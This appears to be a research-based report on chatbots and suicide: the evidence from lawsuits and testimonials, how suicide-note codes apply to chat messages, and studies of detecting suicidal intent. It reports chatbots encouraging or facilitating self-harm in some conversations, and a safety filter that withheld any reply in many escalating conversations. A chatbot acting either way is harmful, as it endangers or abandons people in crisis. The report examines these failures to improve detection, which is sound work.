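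### Eleven deaths among hundreds of millions of users

These cases are an unusual sample. By December 2025, news reports had linked 11 suicides since March 2023 to chatbot use, according to Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an essay by the social worker Stacey Freedenthal. She stresses that these links do not establish that chatbots caused the deaths. She also cites 720,000 suicides worldwide in 2023, about 9 for every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 would do so each year, even if the chatbot had no influence.

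The true number could be quite different, because users are not representative of the world's population. But it is surely at least in the thousands, and the public has read the messages of only a few of these people.

For these few cases to become known, a relative had to find the conversations, which is impossible if the person deleted them or nobody can unlock the phone. The family then had to be willing to publish them or go to court. Families are unlikely to sue if the chatbot answered well and the person died anyway. The known cases therefore probably contain more bad replies than the unknown ones, and more of the long, intimate exchanges that attract newspaper coverage.

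Adam was also spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT by March, according to the complaint. OpenAI's figures, reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), put the average for teenagers at under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 percent used it for more than three hours in a row. OpenAI has an obvious interest in publishing reassuring numbers, and an average over all teenagers doesn't describe those at risk, but Adam's use was still clearly extreme.

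Almost nothing is known about people at risk who write a few messages on one bad night and never return to the subject, though there may be many of them.

### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Freedenthal's essay also includes accounts from people who said chatbots had helped them. One woman told the Boston Globe that ChatGPT had stopped her several times from ending her life. A reader whose partner had died by suicide wrote that it helped to say openly that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police.

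An anonymous software engineer describes deciding to end her life and first showing ChatGPT her suicide note. ChatGPT answered the reasons in the note one by one, drawing on what she had told it in earlier conversations, and she credits it with saving her life. Her message was a disclosure and perhaps a goodbye. She may also have been testing whether anyone would object, and she might not have been able to say which of these she intended.

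In one study Freedenthal cites, 3 percent of participants said that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide, although the researchers had not asked about suicide. In another, almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a chatbot reported whether it had improved their wellbeing. Two-thirds said yes and 2.9 percent, about seven people, said no.

These reports have the opposite bias to the court cases, because they come only from people who survived. People who found a chatbot useless are also less likely to keep using it and to volunteer for a study about it. Survivors can't be sure what would have happened without the chatbot, since many suicidal crises pass. Freedenthal herself calls the testimonials anecdotes, and mentions that one viral story of ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack was a hoax.

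It would be unreasonable to dismiss every account of a chatbot helping while accepting the lawsuits' excerpts at face value. Both kinds of story are plausible given what chatbots have written. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that when users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent of these cases. Anthropic found in 2025 that people's language usually became more positive during a supportive conversation with Claude, but a cheerful last message is weak evidence of how someone will feel the following week, as Sophie's reassurance to her parents suggests.

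In newer studies, researchers ask living users about their conversations. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) asked people to describe the most memorable time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, with separate answers for suicidal thoughts with a plan and suicidal thoughts with no intention of making one. People probably described their best and worst conversations rather than forgettable ones. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) combined Reddit posts with a survey of 202 people who had recently had mental health problems. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more replies that facilitated harm, more reliance on the chatbot and more destabilising experiences. They may also have raised riskier subjects or used chatbots more, so the survey can't show that the chatbot made them worse.

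The same study found that people most often turned to AI because of what they thought would happen if they told a person, not because they couldn't get care. This fits the account of the reader who was glad nobody called the police, and Reiley's suspicion that her daughter held back from her therapist for fear of being sent to hospital. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, the people around Sophie would have seen more of her distress, and that Sophie might still be alive. But the software engineer had confided in no one else, and without ChatGPT might have told nobody.

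## Which signals from notes carry over to chat messages, and which do not?

A coder reading a collection of suicide notes already knows what the texts are, so when an apology appears, the coder only has to label it. A chatbot must first work out whether an apology has anything to do with suicide, which it almost never does. OpenAI estimated that about one message in 2,000 contains any sign of suicidal ideation or intent. At that base rate, a signal would have to be about 2,000 times as common in those messages as in all the others for a message containing it to have an even chance of being suicidal. Nobody has shown that any code from the notes meets that threshold.

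A code could still give a chatbot a good reason to ask a question, which is a much easier standard to meet.

### A finished letter and half a conversation

A suicide note is usually complete and read as a whole, whereas a chat message is one turn in an exchange, and the person may explain it or take it back later, or may have explained it days earlier. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker of the mental health chatbot Ash, examined 20,000 Ash conversations in *Beyond Simulations* and found that people often expressed risk indirectly and in their own idiom. One user had set up a private shorthand for suicidal thoughts and for how close they felt to acting, so the later messages would have been meaningless to anyone who had missed the explanation.

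Notes and chat messages also have different readers. Most notes go to family members, who already know the people and events in the writer's life. A chatbot has only what the person has typed, but it can reply while the person is still in the conversation. Its replies also affect what the person writes next. A hypothetical answer such as "no, not like that" could be reassuring or alarming, depending on the question.

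People usually write a suicide note after deciding to die, although some survive and some notes still express doubt. People who write to chatbots are often undecided, as Sophie Rottenberg was. *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* (Ptaszynski, Zasko-Zielinska and colleagues, 2021) points out that a note doesn't have to announce the decision, because the circumstances in which people find it make the decision obvious. The writer can go straight to explaining it. In a chat, only the person's own words can reveal a decision. A plain statement of intent is therefore the most useful thing a chat message can contain, but the 2011 labels left it out.

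*Written Goodbyes* (Busso and Combei, 2024) compared letters with social media posts in a collection of 76 suicide notes from 1902 to 2023. It considered the type of text, along with the writer's age and gender, as possible influences on content and style. A chat message is less like a letter than a post is, since a post still has an audience and usually makes sense by itself.

### Six codes in a chat window

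In the table below, "carries over" means the message alone is a good reason to ask about suicide. "Only with context" means the message is a good reason to ask if other messages point the same way. "Fails" means the code would flag too many ordinary messages to be useful. The verdicts are judgements based mostly on research into notes, because nobody has measured these codes in chats. All the messages are invented.

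| Code | Message | Innocent readings | What would settle it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | "there's no point, it never gets better" | A job hunt, a losing team, low mood without suicidal thoughts | What "it" is, and how long the person has felt this way | Only with context |
| Burden | "my kids would have it easier without me" | Guilt about long working hours, moving out after a separation | Whether "without me" means dead or living elsewhere | Carries over |
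| Farewell | "i think this is the last time we'll talk" | Switching to another app, cancelling a subscription | Why it is the last time, and whether the person is also saying goodbye to people | Only with context |
| Instructions and giving things away | "write out how to feed my cat, for my sister" | A holiday, an operation, moving in together | Why the sister needs it, and when the person will be back | Only with context |
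| Apology and love | "sorry for everything, love you" | Good manners, a joke, a draft text to a partner | Who it is for, and what the person is sorry about | Fails |
| Structural features | "Dr Shah Tues 3pm, bring $20" | An appointment | Nothing about the form would help | Fails |

Expressions of hopelessness seem likely to carry over from notes to chat messages, but they are ambiguous because people use the same words about coursework and about their lives. To address this, the detector in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses a language model to record separately whether a text expresses suicidal intent and whether it is metaphorical or exaggerated. In one sample output, the model labels a remark about homework as hyperbole. Early trials in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*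 suggest that ordinary depression is harder to distinguish from suicidal thinking than exaggeration is.

Wording is of limited help in chat messages. Ioannou and Debowska cite work by Gregory, who found that people who weren't suicidal tended to explain an imagined suicide with stock phrases such as "I've had enough", and to express strong anger or hatred. Genuine notes gave a specific explanation or none. It would be a mistake to treat a stock phrase in a chat as a sign of safety, because Gregory's finding concerns people inventing a motive. Someone in real distress may use a stock phrase because it is the easiest thing to type.

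Of the codes, burden seems most likely to carry over to chat messages, because it is a belief rather than a convention of letter-writing and can be expressed in a single line. People also have fewer innocent reasons to tell a chatbot that their children would be better off without them than to say that something is pointless. Joiner's comparison of people who died with people who survived supports burden as a signal, while the evidence for the other codes is less consistent. The wording still matters, since "The band would be better without me" is probably about the band rather than suicide. Many people who are old or ill also feel like a burden without any thought of suicide, so such a message justifies asking about suicide but not concluding that the person is suicidal. Most notes never mention being a burden, so a chatbot shouldn't infer anything from its absence.

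A goodbye is much weaker evidence, because ordinary conversations often end with one. Even in notes posted online, people who later posted again said goodbye about as often as those who stopped posting. Sophie Rottenberg and Austin Gordon left their goodbyes for other people, so a request for help with a farewell letter to one's parents is more informative than a farewell to the chatbot. A final-sounding remark is more concerning if the person disclosed suicidal thoughts last week, mainly because of that disclosure.

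Almost every message to a chatbot is an instruction, such as "Shorten my cover letter", so the code for instructions has to be narrowed to cover only arrangements for the writer's own absence. Shneidman and Farberow's reasoning about instructions should then still apply, and someone preparing a household for their death might well send the message about the cat. But travellers, surgical patients and people making wills make similar arrangements.

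Such preparations may also be hard to find. In *PsyGUARD*, Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024) coded 14,800 Chinese texts, including 4,000 messages from real conversations between people and machines, using categories adapted from clinical scales instead of suicide notes. Their annotators assigned 2,809 labels for suicidal ideation but only 155 for a plan and 22 for preparatory acts. People may rarely mention preparations, or they may mention them without mentioning suicide. In the second case, an annotator reading the message about the cat on its own would have had no reason to label it.

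Apology and love are among the most common themes in suicide notes, but they are close to useless as signals in chats. People apologise to chatbots and thank them out of habit, and Gordon told ChatGPT that he loved it to see what it would say. An apology for something that hasn't happened yet, like "sorry for what this will do to them", deserves attention because "this" refers to something the person may be planning.

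The affection in notes could mislead a detector built around mood. In *Cognitive Networks and Text Analysis Identify Anxiety as a Key Dimension*, Stella, Swanson and colleagues (2025) compared the 139 notes from their earlier network study with lists of emotion words written by 200 people with high or low depression, anxiety and stress. The links between words in the notes overlapped most with those in the lists from people with low anxiety. The overlap was only moderate, and the study again compared letters with word lists. Still, a program that looks for anxious language could easily rate a suicide note as calm, and it might also miss the danger in a calm chat message.

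Structural features do not carry over to chat messages because they mostly identify a text as a letter. The names, numbers and short sentences that helped identify genuine notes are also typical of messages typed on a phone.

Ptaszynski and colleagues found that counting death words is also unreliable on Reddit, where gaming forums are full of talk about death. In their data, death words pointed to suicidal posts only when they appeared with other kinds of language, such as first-person pronouns or words about the future. Even in high-risk forums, death words were misleading when they appeared with apostrophes. The researchers concluded that LIWC, the word-counting program, is unsuitable for this research because it ignores context.

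### The Cincinnati group began asking questions

John Pestian's group, which ran the 2011 competition, moved from studying notes to studying living patients. Pestian and Grupp-Phelan's *A controlled trial using natural language processing to examine the language* describes recorded conversations with 30 suicidal adolescents in an emergency department and 30 matched controls, who had come in with orthopaedic injuries. The group's program classified 58 of the 60 correctly.

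*A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying the Thought Markers of Suicidal Subjects* (2017) reported a later, larger study of 379 people at three sites. Of these, 130 were suicidal, 126 had a mental illness but were not suicidal, and 123 were neither suicidal nor mentally ill. Each answered five open questions on topics such as hope, anger and emotional pain. A program that analyzed both their words and their voices sorted them into the three groups with up to 85 percent accuracy, compared with about a third for guessing.

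The hospital's press release, *Using a Patient's Own Words Machine Learning Automatically Identifies Suicidal Behavior* (2016), also gives a figure of "up to 93 percent accurate" for identifying a suicidal person. This appears to be an AUC, not the share of people classified correctly. *A Feasibility Study Using a Machine Learning Suicide Risk Prediction Model* (Cohen, Wright-Berryman and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.93 for the same study, but only when suicidal patients were compared with people who had no mental illness. The AUC fell to 0.87 when the controls included people with a mental illness, who are harder to tell apart from suicidal patients and more like the people a chatbot would need to distinguish.

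The models later faced people from other places, with somewhat lower scores.

| Where the language came from | Who the suicidal people were compared with | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 379-person study | Controls without mental illness | 0.93 |
| 379-person study | Controls with and without mental illness | 0.87 |
| 267 therapy sessions with 60 young people | Sessions in which the client reported no recent suicidal thoughts | 0.78 |
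| 70 patients in two emergency departments in the southeastern US | Patients with no history of mental illness or suicide risk | 0.81 |

The therapy result is respectable given that the therapists changed the questions and asked them in their own way. But it is less certain than one would expect from 267 sessions, because 36 of the 70 sessions counted as suicidal came from one therapist's nine clients. The questionnaire item used to define suicidal sessions also covered self-harm and being better off dead, so it may have counted some young people who had no thoughts of suicide.

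The emergency department study, *Integration and Validation of a Natural Language Processing Machine Learning Suicide Risk* (2022), shows what such an AUC can mean in practice. If staff had treated every score of 50 percent or more as positive, the program would have flagged 20 of the 37 suicidal patients and 2 of the 33 others. The flag would have been quite informative (a likelihood ratio of about 9), but it would have missed 17 people who were in hospital because they were suicidal. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

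All these results depend on people being asked about hope, secrets, anger, fear and emotional pain. Suicide experts had helped choose the questions to draw out emotional language. The emergency patients said 593 words on average, nearly six times the length of an average Cincinnati note and about as many as 37 of Sophie's published messages.

The best model in the therapy study also appears to have depended on the questions asked. Its five most important features, with words reduced to their roots, were "feel like", "me angry", "I be angry", "no no" and "depression". "I be angry" looks like an answer to a question about anger, and "no no" like an answer to almost any question. A request for a recipe will contain little that a model relying on such phrases can use. In 2020, Cohen and colleagues were still investigating whether their models needed the questions.

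Other research suggests that language signals depend partly on whether people are answering questions. *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data* compared the language of acutely suicidal people with that of others, in interviews and in their Instagram captions. The acutely suicidal group used more negative emotion words in the interviews. In the captions, they used slightly fewer on average, but the difference was not significant. With only about 50 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. In *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression*, which tried to distinguish suicidal ideation from depression, the most informative language features came from answers to a question about suicide.

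The Cincinnati studies therefore provide little evidence about programs that silently scan whatever people type. They are more encouraging for chatbots that ask questions, which a coder reading a note cannot do. People may still answer differently when typing to a machine than when speaking to a clinician, and nobody has tested the Cincinnati questions with typed answers to a machine.

### Online posts in place of notes

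Suicide notes are scarce, so some researchers have combined them with online posts, which are plentiful. In *Automatic identification of suicide notes with a transformer-based deep learning model*, Zhang, Schoene and Ananiadou (2021) added posts by people who had expressed suicidal thoughts to notes by people known to have died by suicide. The posts came from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and the researchers did not know what had happened to the people who wrote them.

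They justified merging the two sets of texts by comparing them with LIWC. Most features were similar, and only a few differed by more than half a standard deviation. Those few included emotion, informal language and the word "you". One would expect these features to differ between a letter to a wife and a post to strangers, so the comparison could equally have been a reason to keep the sets apart.

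The merged collection had 659 texts, averaging 143 words. About 3.7 percent of the words expressed positive emotion and 4.1 percent negative emotion, whereas in the Cincinnati notes positive words outnumbered negative ones by more than two to one. The two studies used different versions of LIWC, so the comparison is approximate. Even so, the merged texts seem to have less of the affection typical of notes, and a model trained on them may have learned to recognise distressed posts at least as much as suicide notes.

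The model classified texts as suicide notes, last statements by prisoners executed in Texas, or posts from Reddit forums on subjects like fitness and parenting. It used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to relate every word to every other word, and then a second network to process the sequence forwards and backwards. Its F1 score was 0.88 for the suicide notes and 0.949 overall.

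The overall figure is higher partly because 2,000 of the 3,090 texts were the ordinary Reddit posts, which were the easiest to recognise. The researchers had checked that these posts contained nothing obviously suicidal. The model never had to tell a suicidal person from someone who was miserable but not suicidal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had few notes and could not be sure what happened to the writers, but still conclude that the method could help identify suicide risk on social media.

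In *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues applied the codes to posts alone, without notes. They used Joiner's interpersonal theory to label 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. A lack of belonging appeared in 13.7 percent of posts, perceived burdensomeness in 5.8 percent, and the third part of the theory, being able to act despite the fear of death and pain, in 3.3 percent.

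Lack of belonging was more than twice as common as burden in the posts, roughly as in notes. This is mild evidence that the themes carry over to online writing, at least to posts with a median length of 94 words. The percentages are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the method.

A language model turned each post into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists, and did the same for phrases typical of each theme. A post counted as expressing burden if its average similarity to phrases about self-hatred and phrases about being a liability exceeded 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. An invented post like "it's simple, they'd cope better without me" could score too low to count because the writer sounds practical rather than self-hating. No human coder read most of the posts, but experts who checked a selection of the labels agreed with 88 to 94 percent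 of them.

The labels overlap suspiciously often. All three parts of the theory appeared together in 1,508 posts, compared with about 16 expected if they were unrelated. But in the Tasmanian notes, burden and lack of belonging occurred together barely more often than chance would predict. People posting on a suicide forum may have all three problems at once, or a long, intense post may resemble every list of suicidal phrases to some degree.

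Shimgekar and colleagues call those 1,508 posts "lethally suicidal", a term from the theory, which predicts that people with all three characteristics are in the greatest danger. The researchers did not know whether any of the writers later attempted suicide, so they could not use the posts to test that prediction.

### Short messages with and without context

Group chat messages are closer than suicide notes to what people send a chatbot. For *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. They searched for messages containing any of 3,508 warning words or phrases, then grouped each match with the messages around it. This produced 13,312 segments of about 19 messages each, with an average of roughly 28 Chinese characters per message.

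Psychology students helped sort the segments into six categories, from no risk to a suicide attempt or encouraging others to die. Context could change the category. In one case, a message mentioned suicide explicitly, but a friend's reply showed that the writer had just lost a game, so the experts rated the risk as low.

Implicit signals were more common than explicit ones. Among the segments with suicidal ideation, behaviour or attempts, 37.6 percent contained only implicit signals, such as slang, metaphors and words that sound like other words. A codebook written for suicide notes to relatives would have missed much of this vocabulary, so the researchers had to collect it from the chats. A language model proposed entries, and two psychology experts checked them.

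The researchers then gave language models three labelled examples for each category, along with either the whole segment or only the message that had triggered the search. The table shows the F1 averaged over the six categories.

| Model | Whole segment | One message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.764 | 0.734 | −0.030 |
| GPT-5 | 0.720 | 0.692 | −0.028 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.773 | 0.713 | −0.060 |
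| Qwen3-32B | 0.625 | 0.679 | +0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training on this task | 0.842 | 0.749 | −0.093 |

Context usually helped, but most of these results don't support Wang and colleagues' description of it as essential. Of the 21 models in their main comparison, 18 did worse without context, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost only about 0.03. The other three did better with a single message, perhaps because the extra conversation made the task harder. The benefit was clearer among the seven models that the researchers trained on the task, which all scored about 0.03 to 0.09 higher with the whole segment.

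The design probably understates how much context matters. The single message always contained a warning word and came from a group about suicide, so it was never a random one. The researchers also had 17 models vote on the labels and excluded the 36 percent of cases without a two-thirds consensus. Those were presumably the ambiguous cases, where the surrounding messages would have helped most.

When the researchers instead hid all the warning words but left the rest of the conversation, the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only about 0.02. So the models could often manage with either the warning words or the rest of the conversation. A chatbot has neither when someone opens a new chat with an innocent-looking message, such as a question about feeding a cat.

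Context also builds up gradually in a chat. When models were given only the first part of a segment, they recognised harmless conversations well but did poorly on suicide attempts. The attempts became much easier to identify only near the end of the segment. Even with whole segments, five of the six models examined in detail recognised 45 to 59 percent of the attempts, while the sixth, DeepSeek-R1, recognised 82 percent.

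These models are no longer the newest, and a group chat differs from a conversation with a chatbot. In the groups, friends' replies supplied some of the context. A chatbot doesn't have those replies, but a person talking to it alone may be more open.

### The test nobody has run

No published study appears to have trained a detector on suicide notes and then tested it on messages to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues trained a model partly on notes but tested it on more texts from the same sources. Elsayed, ElSayed and Ozer (2024), in *CautionSuicide*, designed a detector mainly for chatbots. Qiu and colleagues coded real messages to machines but took their categories from clinical scales. They warned that social media data may not suit counselling conversations because people express themselves differently in the two settings.

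In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), evaluators played fictional clients. They started with statements that each expressed one risk factor, reworded them as something the client might type, sent them to a chatbot and assessed the reply. The same procedure would work with codes from notes. An evaluator could turn the code "instructions" into the message about the cat and assess the reply. This would test how the chatbot responds to a code, but not whether people in danger send such messages.

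Testing that would require messages from people whose suicidal intent had been established independently, through a clinical interview or by following them over time, and from people who were distressed but not suicidal. Researchers could then use these messages to compare a detector trained only on notes with one trained on chats. The data would be hard to get because the 2011 notes are no longer available and the companies that hold the chats seldom learn what happened to the people who wrote them.

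A detector trained only on suicide notes would probably do badly on chat messages because it would be detecting the features of a letter. Training it on the coded themes instead of the raw words should help it detect messages about feeling like a burden, but it would still associate suicidal intent with apologies and expressions of love.

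## How well do chatbots detect suicidal intent in conversation?

Chatbots can learn to recognize suicidal intent without using suicide notes. General language models now do most of the detection, and they can do it while writing the reply, in a separate check on each message, or in a review of the whole conversation. These methods use different amounts of text and miss different cases.

### Where detection happens

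Ash, the mental health chatbot that Stamatis and colleagues studied, has two detectors. Its makers trained the conversational model to offer a crisis line when it detects risk during the conversation. A separate classifier monitors only the user's messages. A fast program flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks the flagged messages. If the language model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with sources of help, regardless of what the chatbot is writing.

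To find out what these detectors missed, the researchers had another language model review whole conversations, four times each. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, it flagged 576 at least once. The classifier had caught 300 of them. Psychologists read the other 276 and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45. In 42 of those, the conversational model had already offered a crisis line. In a December sample of the same size, the researchers counted only the 224 conversations flagged in at least three of the four reviews. The classifier had caught 156. Psychologists confirmed 35 of the other 68, and the conversational model had offered crisis resources in all 35.

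The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the conversational model offered help in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal thoughts. So the classifier caught at most 85 percent of the cases the reviews found (456 of 536). The psychologists didn't read those 456, so some may have been false alarms, which would make the true share lower. These figures are a good reason to use both detectors.

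A classifier can miss suicidal thoughts expressed in a private shorthand. In a case reported by Stamatis and colleagues, a user explained the symbols and colours they used for such thoughts. The classifier did not flag later messages that contained only the symbols and colours, but the conversational model recognised them, presumably because it had access to the earlier explanation.

A separate filter can also react to the wrong messages. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians had written the user's side. One model returned no text in 34.2 percent of the conversations that followed a pattern of escalation, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide. The researchers describe this as a safety filter responding to the wrong signal.

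A detector has the most text to work with when it reviews a conversation that has ended. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes this arrangement in Sona, a mental health chatbot. After each conversation, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 read the full transcript, with summaries of up to five earlier conversations as background, and alerted a team of clinicians if it found evidence of risk.

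The researchers also tested this reviewer on dialogues from *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026). It flagged all 58 dialogues that clinical experts had labelled as showing active suicidal ideation, and only 2 of 309 that showed no crisis. However, the comparison left out dialogues with weaker warning signs, which are the most likely to cause mistakes.

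A review may run only after the person has left the conversation. Sona's clinicians first tried to contact people about 11 minutes after an alert, on average, but reached only 73 of the 172 who triggered one. But a review can detect changes that no single message contains. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues that risk often builds up over days or weeks, for example through withdrawal from other people or loss of sleep, while each reply looks harmless on its own.

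### A statement 200 turns into a conversation

Most tests of detection use short exchanges, but Sophie Rottenberg wrote to ChatGPT for months. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how detection changes as a conversation gets longer. The researchers took 400 statements validated by clinicians, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, and inserted them into transcripts at depths from 0 to 200 speaker turns. Five of the transcripts came from psychotherapy and three were synthetic.

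Forty-nine language models and eight clinicians each judged whether suicidal ideation was present in the same conversations. For example, the invented line "some nights I think about ending my life" might appear at the very start, or only after 200 turns about a divorce and a difficult boss. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't easily choose the most striking analysis afterwards.

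In every model family, F1 scores fell as the conversation went on. Larger and newer models did better, but their scores fell too. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and at 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models, which companies sell access to but don't release, still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

The scores are better than those of most of the clinicians, which suggests that a good model can spot a suicidal statement in a long conversation. But the scores decline as the conversation goes on, which suggests that a short test is not enough to show that a chatbot is safe. Some conversations run far beyond 200 turns, and a model's score can start high and fall a lot before anyone notices.

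The researchers therefore tested twelve of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The changes in F1 depended on the content of the preceding conversation, not on its length alone. Scores fell most when the conversation was adversarial, meaning that someone had designed it to undermine the model's usual behaviour. A thousand turns of ordinary conversation may lower the scores less than a shorter adversarial exchange. It would be useful to know whether months of role-play, like Sophie's with Harry, also lower them.

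The researchers also tried repeating the instructions, which raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in the therapy transcripts and recovered 89 percent of the loss. In the adversarial conversations, it raised F1 by 0.08 and recovered only 38 percent. Dividing the gains by the recovery rates suggests the models had lost very roughly 0.13 in F1 in the therapy transcripts and 0.21 in the adversarial conversations.

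If a reminder restores most of the score, the drop probably came more from the models losing track of the task than from losing the ability to recognise a suicidal statement. This is encouraging for separate classifiers, because a company can repeat their instructions with every message. It is less encouraging for the chatbot itself, which has to notice a suicidal statement while helping with something else, such as a recipe or a job application, when the user has never asked it to look for one.

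The test is also artificial because the statements came from outside the transcripts, whereas a real disclosure usually follows from what the person has already said. Some of the statements may have been easy to spot because they didn't fit, and others may have made little sense.

### The same messages in three formats

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, used disclosures that did develop gradually. They wrote twelve stories of five messages each. In eight, the risk of suicide increased from one message to the next, while the other four described severe distress without suicidal thoughts. The researchers gave each message to ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao in three formats: alone in a new chat, together with all the earlier messages in a single prompt, and as part of a continuing chat.

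| Format | Replies that recognised suicide risk | Replies that wrongly saw suicide risk in the other stories |
|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 65% | 12% |
| All messages so far in one prompt | 85% | 22% |
| Continuing chat | 71% | 18% |

The models recognised the risk less often in the continuing chat than in the single prompt, although both contained the same disclosures. The cause is uncertain because the single prompt also included an instruction to consider everything the person had written, which may have worked like the reminders in Kalinich and colleagues' experiment. Collecting the messages into one prompt also nearly doubled the rate of false alarms compared with showing each message alone, so some of the improvement may come from the models mentioning suicide more readily.

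These percentages come from only twelve stories, and they depend on how the raters defined recognition. A reply counted only if it explicitly acknowledged possible suicide or self-harm. If a chatbot had responded to a hint by asking how the person was sleeping, the raters would have counted that as a miss.

Byun and colleagues also report that models perform significantly worse on dialogues than on static texts. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated dialogues and found that systems with similar overall accuracy differed widely on the high-risk cases, and that the gaps grew over several turns. Arnaiz-Rodriguez (2026) reports that every model tested handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly.

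In the Chinese group chats of SuiChat-CN, by contrast, the surrounding messages usually helped a little. The two findings are compatible because about 19 messages selected from around a warning word are likely to contain clues, while 200 turns about other things mostly add text to process. A company could therefore give a detector the new message and any earlier disclosures instead of the entire history.

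### Clinicians and an automated judge

Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) automates the whole test. One language model plays a person in distress in a conversation with the chatbot, and another, called the judge, rates the conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared an early version of the judge with clinicians.

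The study used profiles of ten invented people at different levels of suicide risk. Three language models each played all ten people in conversations with three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3), which produced 90 conversations of up to 20 turns. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it came from. They rated whether the chatbot had detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human help, been supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. The options for each point were "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

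| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the clinicians' majority | 0.81 |
| Three other judges, with the clinicians' majority | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| The same judge, over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

The clinicians' alpha is much higher than the 0.546 for the suicide notes in the 2011 competition. But the clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate what a chatbot had done, which is easier than naming the emotion in a sentence. They had also trained together and received feedback, and they all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so clinicians elsewhere would probably agree less.

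The judge's 0.81 doesn't mean it is better than a clinician, because a majority of three evens out individual mistakes and is therefore easier to agree with than any one person. When the researchers treated the judge as an additional rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

The most common remaining disagreement, at 28 percent, was between opposite ends of the scale, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". This can happen because a single item sometimes decides the whole rating. If one clinician thinks that "are you safe tonight?" (an invented example) is a clear question about safety and another doesn't, their ratings can end up that far apart. The automated judges identified only 77 to 85 percent of the cases that a majority of clinicians had rated as having high potential for harm.

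The chatbots detected possible risk very well. Clinicians faulted a chatbot for failing to recognise or respond to it in only 4 of their 270 ratings (1.5 percent). They complained far more often that a chatbot had noticed the risk but hadn't asked about it.

Guarded people are harder to simulate. The researchers told the models how openly each invented person should disclose suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' impression of that openness matched the instruction only 37 percent of the time. The clinicians also found how the simulated people communicated only somewhat realistic. We can therefore learn little from the low miss rate about people who drop one hint and change the subject.

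Rein and colleagues found more variation among models. The median model met 82.5 percent of their criteria for identifying a crisis, the best met 93.3 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model overall, met 20.2 percent.

### When the experts disagree

All these scores measure agreement with the clinicians' answer, but clinicians often disagree with each other about real messages. In one test, five clinical experts independently labelled 200 segments of real conversations with a mental health chatbot and disagreed substantially about which ones showed a risk of suicide or another crisis.

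The same test showed that a detector's performance depends heavily on its instructions. The researchers gave one language model five prompts, each telling it to flag risk more readily than the last. With the least sensitive prompt, the model missed 87 percent of the segments that showed risk according to the clinicians' consensus. With the most sensitive one it missed none, but raised more false alarms. Results on how well a model detects suicidal intent mean little unless we know what the prompt told it to look for and how cautious to be.

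The model's errors were mostly on segments that the clinicians had disagreed about. The researchers concluded that most errors reflected uncertainty that nobody can remove, rather than a failure of the model. This is partly right, because if three clinicians see risk in a segment and two don't, a model that agrees with the two hasn't made an obvious mistake. But the person who wrote the message either was or wasn't having suicidal thoughts. The clinicians' disagreement shows that the text is ambiguous, and a chatbot can often clear that up by asking the person.

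Experts can disagree about what counts as recognising a crisis. In *DistressBench*, clinicians agreed 75.1 percent of the time on whether a reply had identified the crisis, the lowest figure for any of the seven qualities they rated. Rein and colleagues traced this to an unstated rule about whether a reply had to name the person's distress. Some clinicians expected it to, while others accepted replies that conveyed understanding indirectly.

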